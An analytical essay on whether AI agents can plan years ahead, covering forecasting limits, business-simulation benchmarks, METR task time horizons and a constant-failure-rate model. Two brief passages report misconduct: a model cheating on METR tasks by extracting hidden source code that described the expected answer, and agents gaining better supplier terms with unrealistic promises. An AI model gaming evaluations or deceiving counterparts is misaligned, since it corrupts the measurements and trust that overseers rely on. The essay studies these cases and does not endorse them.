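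Even so, the results cast doubt on the idea that people are already close to the limit. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that the best human forecasters were as good at distinguishing what would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days, so skill extended their range fivefold, at least within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would do no better than equal trained people at forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists this among the predictions that evidence has refuted or soon will. That may be premature, because AI that only equals trained people fits their prediction. A tournament win is evidence against it, but *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with an AI start-up, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

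He attributes AI's advantage mainly to thoroughness. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take him a week, and one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Thoroughness helps a lot when the relevant facts exist but few people have read them. It will probably help less in predicting year 10, because many of the relevant facts don't exist yet.

### What leaders' test scores show

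Barak and Edelman also cite evidence about people. They argue that if fast, accurate reasoning were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on tests of it, about three standard deviations above average. Their figures come from Dal Bó and colleagues and cover Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
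|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

Heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on tests of cognitive skill. Barak and Edelman conclude that this skill matters less in jobs with longer horizons. Given how much firms pay these executives, they doubt that firms are simply choosing the wrong people.

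The table can't support that much. The top mark on the test's nine-point scale is only two standard deviations above average, so no occupation could have averaged three above. The leaders' averages are well below the top mark, though, so they aren't all exceptional. The averages also reflect how people are selected for each job. Medical schools select mainly on grades and tests, while boards also look for experience, contacts and the ability to manage people. So a lower average among chief executives doesn't show that a cleverer one would do no better.

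The figures for chief executives suggest that skill still helps at long horizons. Chief executives of larger firms tend to have higher scores, and Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-horizon decisions. Large firms may have more candidates to choose from, but they would have less reason to choose the ones with high scores if skill added little at long horizons.

Commenters on the essay objected more broadly that people may differ little in planning ability compared with the full range possible. Luck and experience could then matter more than people's differences in ability, while a much more capable machine could still plan far better. There is no evidence for this, though it can't be ruled out.

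Forecasting tournaments are a more direct test because they compare predictions with what happened. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that more intelligent participants in that large project made more accurate forecasts, though intelligence was far from the only factor. Most of the forecasts looked one to six months ahead, so the link may not hold for forecasts ten years ahead.

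### Trends that outlast events

A planner may need to predict only broad patterns, not individual events. Ten years from now, July in Stockholm will almost certainly be warmer than January, though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, and a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by then. The actual figures were about 6.1 billion people and 370 parts per million. Muehlhauser chose these forecasts for their clear wording rather than their accuracy, and two forecasts prove little. But population is predictable because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born.

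Many investments depend on quantities such as population. A firm that builds water pipes needs to know roughly how many people will live in a city, but not who will be its mayor. A good deal of long-term planning is therefore still possible despite the limit on predicting events.

An AI would not necessarily plan better than a person, because when a simple trend gives a good forecast, a human chief executive can use the same trend. Barak and Edelman cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer. An AI's extra skill is useful only in the middle range between them. Questions about new nuclear powers seem to fall in that range even 25 years ahead, because the experts beat the baseline by a wide margin. For most quantities a business cares about, nobody has measured how wide the range is.

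### Doing well without seeing far

Small advantages can accumulate. A firm that grows 1% more than its rival each quarter will be 49% larger after ten years, even if it never plans more than a quarter ahead. An AI chief executive might achieve this by setting slightly better prices and spotting problems slightly sooner.

One difficulty with this reply is that a person with AI advisers could get most of the same gains. The AI chief executive would do better only where the person was too slow, too busy or too stubborn to take good advice. That advantage could still matter in a firm that makes thousands of decisions a week, although the person could delegate many of the small ones to AI.

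The other difficulty is that some short-term gains, such as the savings from skipped maintenance, cause losses later. If the firm earned its extra 1% by accepting a 2% risk of bankruptcy each quarter, it would have only about a 45% chance of surviving ten years.

An agent can also shape a future it can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. A firm can sign up customers before it builds a plant, or persuade a government to adopt a standard that its product meets.

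In the plant example, influencing demand would be worth far more than predicting it. The contingent plan makes an average of 65 million. A firm that knew from the first day what demand would be would build the right size at once and average 70 million, so perfect foresight would add only 5 million. If the firm could guarantee high demand, it would build large and make 120 million every time, so the guarantee would be worth up to 55 million.

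An agent can sometimes influence an outcome instead of predicting it. This may be the most important gap in Barak and Edelman's argument, because an agent that can't predict far ahead has a stronger reason to seek control. But control has limits too. A thermostat can control a room's temperature because it gets feedback within minutes and nobody is working against it. A firm may wait years to see what its lobbying achieved, while its rivals lobby for the opposite. The firm also has to know what its own actions will cause, and conditional forecasts like these have been harder for AI. So influence can replace prediction most easily when an agent is powerful, gets quick feedback and faces little opposition.

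### Whether preparation can replace prediction

The plant example seems to fully answer Barak and Edelman, because the firm prepares for both levels of demand without predicting which will come, or even estimating the chances precisely.

But the firm must foresee that demand might be high, recognise the news when it arrives, and have time to expand. Suppose each of these conditions holds with the same probability, given that the earlier ones held. If any fails, the firm never expands, and its small plant makes 40 million on average. If they all hold, the plan makes 65 million. The large plant makes 45 million in either case.

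| Chance that each condition holds | Chance that the branch works | Average profit of the contingent plan (millions) | Chance that four such branches in a row all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 61 | 54% |
| 80% | 51% | 53 | 7% |
| 60% | 22% | 45 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 13% | 43 | 0.02% |

A single branch can be worthwhile even when it usually fails. At 60%, the contingent plan is still very slightly better than the large plant. The last column describes a strategy that works only if four branches succeed in sequence, which is close to what Barak and Edelman mean by three-dimensional chess. At 80%, it succeeds about once in fifteen attempts. A plan with four separate branches, each valuable on its own, would still get about half of their combined value. An agent planning far ahead should therefore prefer several simple preparations to one long chain.

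The table overstates the value of preparation, because it leaves out the loss a firm makes if it misreads the news and expands when demand is low.

Each condition can be hard to meet over decades. Tetlock and colleagues' 1988 list of possible nuclear powers included India, Pakistan and North Korea. Of the countries on the list, only these three had gone on to test weapons as declared nuclear powers by 2022, so experts can sometimes list the right possibilities decades in advance. But the list left out Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which were then part of the Soviet Union. Three years later both were independent countries with Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil, and a government with a plan for every country on the list would have had no plan for either.

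A signal for action must be defined as precisely as a forecast that someone could check. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. A firm that planned to act when forecasts became reliable wouldn't know when to start, because the prediction includes no standard of accuracy. Even a dramatic event can be ambiguous. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't openly declare itself a nuclear power until 1998, so a plan to respond when India "became a nuclear power" could have started in either year. Governments can also stop publishing a statistic that a plan relies on.

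The signal must also come early enough. Two weeks' warning of a flood is enough to move people to safety but not to build a barrier. London's planners can prepare a barrier decades ahead only because they watch the sea level, which changes slowly. Preparation can therefore replace predicting events, but a response that takes years usually requires a signal that is predictable years ahead.

An AI running a firm might gain more by responding faster than by predicting further ahead. If it could cut the time needed to expand a plant from two years to six months, the firm could wait another eighteen months for news about demand before deciding whether to expand. A human chief executive could also save this time by using AI engineers, but might take longer to approve each step.

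### How much of the argument survives

Barak and Edelman are right that forecasts of particular events get worse with distance, and that each gain in skill extends the range of prediction by less. Their argument against elaborate strategies is also strong. A strategy that depends on a series of steps fails if any step fails, and greater intelligence can't supply information that doesn't exist yet. One reader of their essay objected that an AI needs only one such strategy to succeed, but the AI would have to pick that strategy in advance from many that look equally good, which is itself a long-range forecast.

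Research has not shown that forecasting skill stops helping as far ahead as businesses need to plan. The limit on useful prediction is about two weeks for the weather and more than 25 years for some questions about nuclear weapons, but nobody has found it for most of the decisions a chief executive makes. The recent success of AI forecasters doesn't show where that limit is, because their forecasts looked only months ahead.

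Their comparison between the two firms is most convincing as a claim about forecasting. If a human chief executive can buy the same forecasts as an AI one, better prediction gives the AI little advantage. Firms have already begun to buy such forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes a start-up that supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. But a chief executive also has to act on forecasts, keep track of thousands of commitments and influence other people. An AI could be much better or much worse than a person at those tasks, however far ahead prediction turns out to be possible.

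## Testing agents in simulated companies

Because nobody can rerun a real decade, researchers test long-term planning in simulated companies, where a year of business can pass in an hour or two. These simulations reproduce some difficulties of long-term planning on a small scale, such as having to spend money weeks before it produces revenue and to infer what customers want from indirect signs. The final balance gives a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan.

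### A software company over 500 days

The simulation by Chen and colleagues is one of the most demanding. The agent runs a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 days. The run ends in bankruptcy if cash falls below zero. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also write programs that search 19 tables of company records.

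The market has 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can find only by paying for market research. Each group responds differently to prices, quality and advertising. Customers pay once every 30 days, so a mistake may not show up until their next bill is due. The length of a research project and the improvement it brings are both unpredictable. A competitor keeps raising customers' expectations, and it copies broad product improvements faster than those aimed at a single group. At the start of each week, the software clears the agent's history, keeping only its instructions and a memory file that the agent edits.

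Sixteen models ran the company three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 | 500 |
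| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | None | 3 | 36 |
| Fixed rule, one run | $15.8 million | 0 | 500 |

Only the top three models finished any run with more cash than they started with. Ranking models by their best run overstates how well erratic models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs, so its average is $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but even its best run lost 63% of the starting cash.

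No model matched the fixed rule, which doesn't use a language model. The rule sets its prices once and sells to a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for those customers and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to them. After that it changes little except computing capacity, which it adjusts to recent use.

The comparison is unfair to the models in two ways. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule on the same random seed (the number that sets the simulation's chance events) used in the models' runs, and kept the best version. The rule also used the simulator's own table of which advertising channels work best, while the models had to work this out from sales.

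But the rule's success also reveals a weakness in the test, because an agent could get a very high score without planning for contingencies. The rule is nearly a fixed plan, and it earned more than any model did. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a company could make up to $2.2 billion in this market, so contingency planning may still add a lot. But nobody has found a strategy that comes close to that figure.

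### What the stronger agents did differently

Each week, Chen and colleagues asked the agents to predict their cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt in every run. They may have understood the market better, or they may have kept more closely to a budget, which also makes forecasts more accurate because a young company's cash depends largely on its own spending.

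The two Claude models also wrote more "if this happens, do that" plans in their memos than the weaker models did, and used the word "if" more often. About a month before the end of its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that projected the company's cash at several customer renewal rates. In the worst case, where only 40% renewed, the program switched to a cheaper service and cut support spending to the minimum.

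That is a contingent plan, but little money was at stake compared with the $12.6 million the company already had. The program's projections for the following week ranged from a gain of $24,000 to a loss of $129,000.

### Whether length is the difficulty

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. None of the models they tried finished with more than the starting $1 million. They conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. If so, a long horizon can't be the only reason agents fail.

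The result is hard to interpret, though, because a good strategy may also be losing money on day 50. In its best 500-day run, Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 by day 30 and made its profit later. Customers pay every 30 days, so a company that starts without any can collect at most one or two payments from each by day 50. An agent with only 50 days shouldn't invest as if it had 500, but perhaps nobody could make a profit that quickly. The 50-day scores of the fixed rule, and of an agent that spent as little as possible, would help to show whether the models planned badly or no profit was possible.

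Chen and colleagues got clearer evidence from another experiment, in which they kept the full 500 days but removed the competitor. The task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment used only that model, but the result suggests that a changing market causes much of the difficulty.

Agents can also do well over a long period if they get quick feedback. In *EcoGym*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three simulated businesses that each ran for 365 days. In one, the agent managed an online content platform by choosing one of four actions a day and saw the effect at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1,595 daily users, while three human experts averaged 1,404 after 15 minutes of practice. No model led in all three businesses.

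Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put agents in charge of a lending company's finances for 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from good to bad. This timing also suggests that the agents didn't fail simply because small errors built up over time, which would probably have spread the failures out more.

### What counts as doing well

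A final balance means little unless we know what a good planner could have earned. Four of the tests use different standards of comparison. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents run a small firm that does contract work for clients. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket, and *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop that resells suppliers' goods to other businesses.

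| Business | Models tested | How the models did | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract firm, one year | 12 | Three reliably finished above the starting capital, and the best averaged $1.27 million | Starting capital of $200,000 |
| Lending company, 132 months | 11 | 16% of runs survived, and the best model averaged a score of $79 million | Two finance professionals, who both survived and averaged $152 million |
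| Supermarket, 180 days | 7 | Two survived to the end, and the richer one finished with 24,351 | A policy with hidden information, which finished with 131,510 |
| Online shop | 15 | 51% of runs lost money, and the best model averaged $188,488 | An expert-designed strategy, which earned more than twice as much |

Starting capital is the weakest standard, because it may be easy to beat in a good market and impossible to beat in a bad one. The supermarket's policy is too strong a standard, because it uses facts that the agents have to guess, such as the quality of each supplier. Part of the gap between its results and the agents' therefore comes from information that better planning couldn't have supplied. The supermarket results are also from each model's best run, and even the two survivors finished with less than the 30,000 they started with.

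The online shop has a fairer standard because its expert-designed strategies use only information that the agents can also get. The leading strategy maintains a belief state, a set of probability estimates of demand that it updates as sales come in and uses to decide what to charge, advertise and restock. The agents evidently had enough information to do much better. But the strategy's designers knew how the simulation worked, and they tried a range of strategies before choosing the best.

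The comparison with humans should also be read with caution. The two professionals who ran the lending company may be the same people as the two experts who checked the simulator's accounts, because their years of experience match. If so, they may have known more about the simulator than the agents did. The 16% survival rate is also approximate, because the rates Han and colleagues list for the eleven models average about 19%.

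### A shop with real customers

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built an earlier simulation called Vending-Bench, in which the agent runs a vending machine. Chen and colleagues report that in the simulation's second version, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 over a simulated year, on average across five runs. Its balance grew steadily once it had found suppliers and products that worked, without the long early losses that the software company required. A badly chosen price affects sales the next day, as He and colleagues point out, so the agent has less need to plan ahead. A language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents can win better terms from it with unrealistic promises.

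Andon Labs and Anthropic also let a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money during its first month in spring 2025. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and customers easily talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent agreed and announced an end to the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

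In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase that used newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs. The agent also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare, but people could still persuade the agents to accept bad deals.

Project Vend tests how an agent handles real customers, who try things that no designer of a simulation thought of. However, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together and had no second shop for comparison, so it is hard to tell which change helped most. The shop also needed little long-term planning, because mistakes such as ordering too many snacks show up within weeks.

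### Where the agents go wrong

Many agents failed to gather available evidence. At the lending company, GPT-5.4 looked around in the first month and then took no action in 99% of months until the money ran out. At the contract firm, about a third of clients secretly increase the work by at least three times after the agent accepts a job, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet. An agent can identify these clients from its own record of failed jobs, but in two-thirds of runs its notes never mentioned avoiding any client.

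Gathering evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the supermarket, GPT-5.5 checked all the relevant records before 97% of its orders and price changes. Yet its prices were on average 18% away from the estimated best price, compared with 2% for the policy that could see hidden information. Across all the models, agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the highest-quality one 22% of the time. They could see the low price immediately, but the returns and bad reviews came later.

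Agents also abandoned sound strategies. In one run of the contract firm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for whether its staff could finish a job on time, along with a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in that test, once accepted work from a client it had listed as one to avoid.

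Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ran too many tasks at once. It averaged about seven active tasks and at one point had sixteen, although employees who work on several tasks do each one more slowly. Of the 17 tasks it failed in that run, 41% would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. He and colleagues were partly responsible, because they instructed agents to run several tasks at the same time when possible. But the other eleven models had the same instructions and averaged between 1 and 2.5 active tasks.

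Poor notes also caused problems. Agents in the contract firm can see only their last 20 turns and whatever they have written in a notebook. In tests by He and colleagues, use of the notebook was the best predictor of success, but taking notes frequently wasn't enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5, which came second, yet went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one run, it stopped updating its notes early, so they still listed a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

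A longer memory doesn't reliably solve this, and the choice of what an agent keeps seems to matter more than the amount. When He and colleagues let four models see more of their past turns, three did best with 30 turns, and all four got worse beyond their best setting. On Hu and colleagues' content platform, Gemini 3 Pro also did worse as the history it could see grew from 128 steps to 1,024. In their vending business, however, a separate store of past episodes raised the same model's final net worth from about 11,300 to 18,900.

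### Whether the agents plan for contingencies

Counting the word "if" is weak evidence of contingency planning, because an agent may never do what its memo says. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, broke its own rule after a single turn. A better test would check, for each conditional plan in the memos, whether its condition later came true and whether the agent then followed the plan. Chen and colleagues have published the full record of every run, so other researchers could already do this.

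The best evidence of preparation comes from the lending company. The human professionals raised a lot of money in the first 20 months, while conditions were good, which carried them through the downturn. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, also built up a large reserve and survived 80% of its runs. But the economy followed the same path in every run, so a habit of raising money early would have worked as well as foresight. To distinguish habit from foresight, Han and colleagues could add runs in which the downturn never comes or comes at a different time, and see whether agents respond to the warning signs.

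There are also too few runs to detect small differences between models. Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs, while the far larger Qwen3.5-397B survived one of five. If the two models were equally good and five of their ten runs survived, the smaller model would have at least four of those five about 10% of the time by chance. Adding runs can be expensive. Claude Fable 5's best run at the software company cost $265 in fees, so a hundred runs at that price would cost about $26,500.

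The results also depend on the software around the model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at the software company when Chen and colleagues ran them in popular programming tools instead of the researchers' own simple setup. A model with a low score may therefore still be able to plan, and adding a search method such as FLARE might raise its score.

Finally, a simulation contains only the surprises its designers included. In the contract firm, the main hidden fact is which clients are dishonest. The software company has a wider range of shocks, but it reduces the product to a single measure of quality and leaves out regulation, security and fundraising. An agent that does well may have learned to handle the events in the simulation, which is much easier than preparing for unforeseen ones.

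### A sharper test

A better test of contingency planning would offer the agent a costly option early, vary how informative the later news will be, and check whether the agent's choices change accordingly. The test could use the plant example, with early orders that are right with probability *q* and a neighbour who charges 5 million to keep land free for the expansion. After that payment, the contingent plan is worth 5 + 55*q* million, compared with 45 million for the large plant.

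| How often early orders are right | Small plant with land (millions) | Large plant (millions) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38 | 45 | Large plant |
| 70% | 43.5 | 45 | Large plant |
| 80% | 49 | 45 | Small plant with land |
| 90% | 54.5 | 45 | Small plant with land |
| 100% | 60 | 45 | Small plant with land |

An agent that understands the option should switch at about 73%, or at about 91% if the land costs 15 million. An agent that always buys the land may simply favor having options, and one that never buys it may be comparing only fixed plans.

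Final profit would be a poor way to tell these agents apart. Across the five rows, an agent that always bought the land would average 49 million, and one that always chose correctly would average 50.7 million. Profits vary so much with demand that researchers would need about 17,000 independent runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could detect it almost immediately from the agents' choices in the first row. They could also save the simulation just before the offer and restart it from there many times, which would take far less computation than running the company to the end each time.

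A control version would make the news useless, for instance by requiring the firm to begin any expansion before the orders arrive. The land would then be worth nothing, and an agent that still paid for it would be responding to the idea of flexibility instead of its value. Changing the industry and the numbers would make it harder for a model to rely on a memorised answer.

The test should continue until the orders come in, to show whether the agent acts on them. By then, the software may have cleared the agent's history several times, so the agent will need notes that explain why it bought the land. An agent that chooses correctly on the first day but ignores the orders has a problem with memory or follow-through. If it also fails when the researchers leave its history intact, poor notes can't be the only cause.

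In an easy version, the researchers could tell the agent the value of *q*. In a harder one, the agent would have to estimate it from company records, which might show that early orders gave the right signal in 16 of the last 20 product launches. The online shop built by Pan and colleagues would suit this test. Its market events already come with true and false early signs, so the researchers would only need to vary the share of false ones and add an option worth buying.

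Even this test would make one part of planning too easy, because the agent learns from the offer that the option exists. In the hardest version, the land would instead appear among hundreds of ordinary property listings. The agent would have to realise, before another buyer took the land, that it might need room to expand.

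## What contingency planning implies for capability forecasts

Many forecasts of when AI agents will handle year-long projects start from METR's task time horizon, which measures how difficult a task an agent can finish. The tasks include no decision like the one about the land. Each has a clear goal, and software can check whether the agent reached it.

### How METR times a task

METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks it gives to agents. For most tasks it averages the times of their successful attempts, and where it has no reliable times it uses estimates. Each agent attempts every task six times independently. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR then fits the curve that gives the 50% horizon.

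The people start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would finish sooner, up to ten times faster according to the technology writer Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled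 people, a bias that remains untested.

### Where the horizon stood in late 2026

*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon doubled roughly seven and a half times in those 35 months, or once every 4.7 months.

The recent figures are very rough because the best models now solve some of METR's hardest tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its tasks.

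Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating.

The newest update, from 20 November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who warn in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. METR asked models to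 design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Extending the trend to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings away. When the trend gets there depends mostly on the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months.

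The table counts from May 2026. For 80% success, it starts at four hours, which is Naam's reading of METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months (January 2028) | 26 months (July 2028) |
| 4 months | 28 months (September 2028) | 36 months (May 2029) |
| 7 months | 49 months (June 2030) | 63 months (August 2031) |

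The starting point matters less, but the two ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 are still 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year at the four-month rate.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, that already looked much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at tenfold a year, based on the January figures, and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing spending.

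A 2,000-hour horizon would be hard to check the way METR checks a two-hour one, because timing two people on each of fifty 2,000-hour tasks would take 100 person-years of skilled work.

### Why a 2,000-hour task is not a year-long plan

Even a correct extrapolation would leave out most of what makes planning years ahead difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. Software scores every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Under these conditions, an agent can do without contingency planning. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will transform the economy, but that goes too far, because companies pay for the ability to finish a 12-hour programming task.

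An agent in these tasks can find nearly everything it needs within minutes by reading files or running the code. It still meets surprises, as in METR's typical long task, which is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new problem. Replanning handles these surprises well because the agent can usually undo a bad edit. The agent rarely has to make an irreversible choice before learning which option was right.

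METR's measure also counts only the hours a person would work on a task, not the time spent waiting for information. An analyst could compare the plans for the plant in an afternoon, so the task is short by this measure, even though the news about demand takes three years to arrive. A model with a horizon of a few hours might therefore choose a better plant than a model that could do a year of engineering without help. Even if the second model did that year's work in a month, it would still have to wait for the news.

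Data from inside AI companies show that agents' performance varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 79% of its researchers' tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These tasks are messier than METR's, but most still take hours, so they don't test planning over years either.

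### Failing at a constant rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of human-equivalent work, however much it has already done. Its success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive element. With a half-life of 16 hours, it completes half of all 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. In general,

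success rate = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the half-life. A 2,000-hour task lasts 125 half-lives, so the agent would succeed about twice in 10^38 attempts.

METR's curve leads to a very different result. If the success rate is 80% on four-hour tasks and 50% on 16-hour tasks, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Curve of the kind METR fits |
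|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 29% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 9% |
| 2,000 hours | 2 in 10^38 | 0.8% |

The two columns almost agree over the range that METR can measure, so its data on shorter tasks can't show what happens at 2,000 hours. Both figures in the last row are therefore highly uncertain.

One of METR's results counts against the simplest version of Ord's model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so Ord's model predicts a success rate of 40% to 63% on any task that takes a person between 90 minutes and three hours. With six runs per task, GPT-5 should have succeeded every time on at most about 7% of those tasks and failed every time on at most about 5%. It actually succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Success therefore depends far more on differences between tasks than on an hourly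 risk that is the same for all of them.

This also gives some support to *The latest AI scaling graph*, in which Marcus objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. An agent can find one task trivial and another impossible even when both take a person equally long.

Such differences have a large effect on long tasks. If the agent had a half-life of 2,000 hours on just 1% of 2,000-hour tasks, it would complete 0.5% of all 2,000-hour tasks. That success rate is still low, but about 10^35 times the earlier figure.

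### Whether preparation changes the curve

An agent can lengthen its half-life by repairing its own mistakes. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours makes a fatal mistake about once every 23 hours, or 87 times in 2,000 hours. If it could repair half of these mistakes in time, its half-life would double to 32 hours. To reach a half-life of 2,000 hours, it would have to repair 99.2% of them. Ord's model still holds when agents repair mistakes this way, because the remaining mistakes still occur at a constant rate. Repair may also explain why horizons have grown so quickly. The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

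Repair helps little when the agent can't make its chosen approach work. GPT-5's results suggest this happens often, since six fresh attempts at the same task frequently all failed. In such cases, the agent needs a different approach that is still available.

Suppose a project has ten stages, and each route through a stage has a one-in-three chance of being impossible for the agent. With one route per stage, the agent finishes the project 1.7% of the time. A second route at every stage raises this to 31%, and a third raises it to 69%. The model does not hold when the agent has prepared alternatives like these, because one failure no longer ends the project.

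The calculation assumes that the routes fail independently and that the agent notices in time when one has failed. Both assumptions can be badly wrong. Two suppliers may depend on the same port, and an agent may not notice that its first route has failed until it has spent the whole budget and can't try another.

There is little direct evidence on how much AI agents benefit from preparing alternatives. METR's tasks rarely penalize mistakes, so an agent gains little by preparing for them. In the simulated lending company, failures clustered around the downturn, a pattern that a constant failure rate is unlikely to produce. This suggests the largest risks in a long plan may come from a few outside events, which an agent can prepare for, as well as from its own mistakes.

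### Two ways to misjudge a planner

A forecaster who extends METR's trend may overrate an agent that can execute long tasks but doesn't plan for contingencies. Such an agent could design the large plant, hire the contractors and open on schedule, and by METR's standard it would have completed a very long task. The owner would still earn 20 million less on average than with a small plant and a planned expansion, and the forecaster couldn't see that loss in the record of completed tasks.

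People who extend the trend can reasonably reply that many of them want to know when AI will automate AI research, and that much of this research involves experiments that give results within days. A failed experiment wastes computing power but usually leaves the other choices open, so preparation matters less than it does for a factory. Training on longer tasks may also teach some preparation by itself. A programming agent that saves a working version before a risky change has already learned a simple form of preparation.

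This reply applies only to the extent that research resembles programming. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A laboratory that commits much of its computing power to one training run also faces a decision similar to the one about the plant.

A forecaster can make the opposite mistake of treating unpredictability as a limit on what any planner can achieve, and Barak and Edelman come close to doing so. The firm in the plant example gains from preparing even though it forecasts demand no better. An agent that prepared this way for dozens of separate uncertainties could do much better than one would expect from its forecasts alone.

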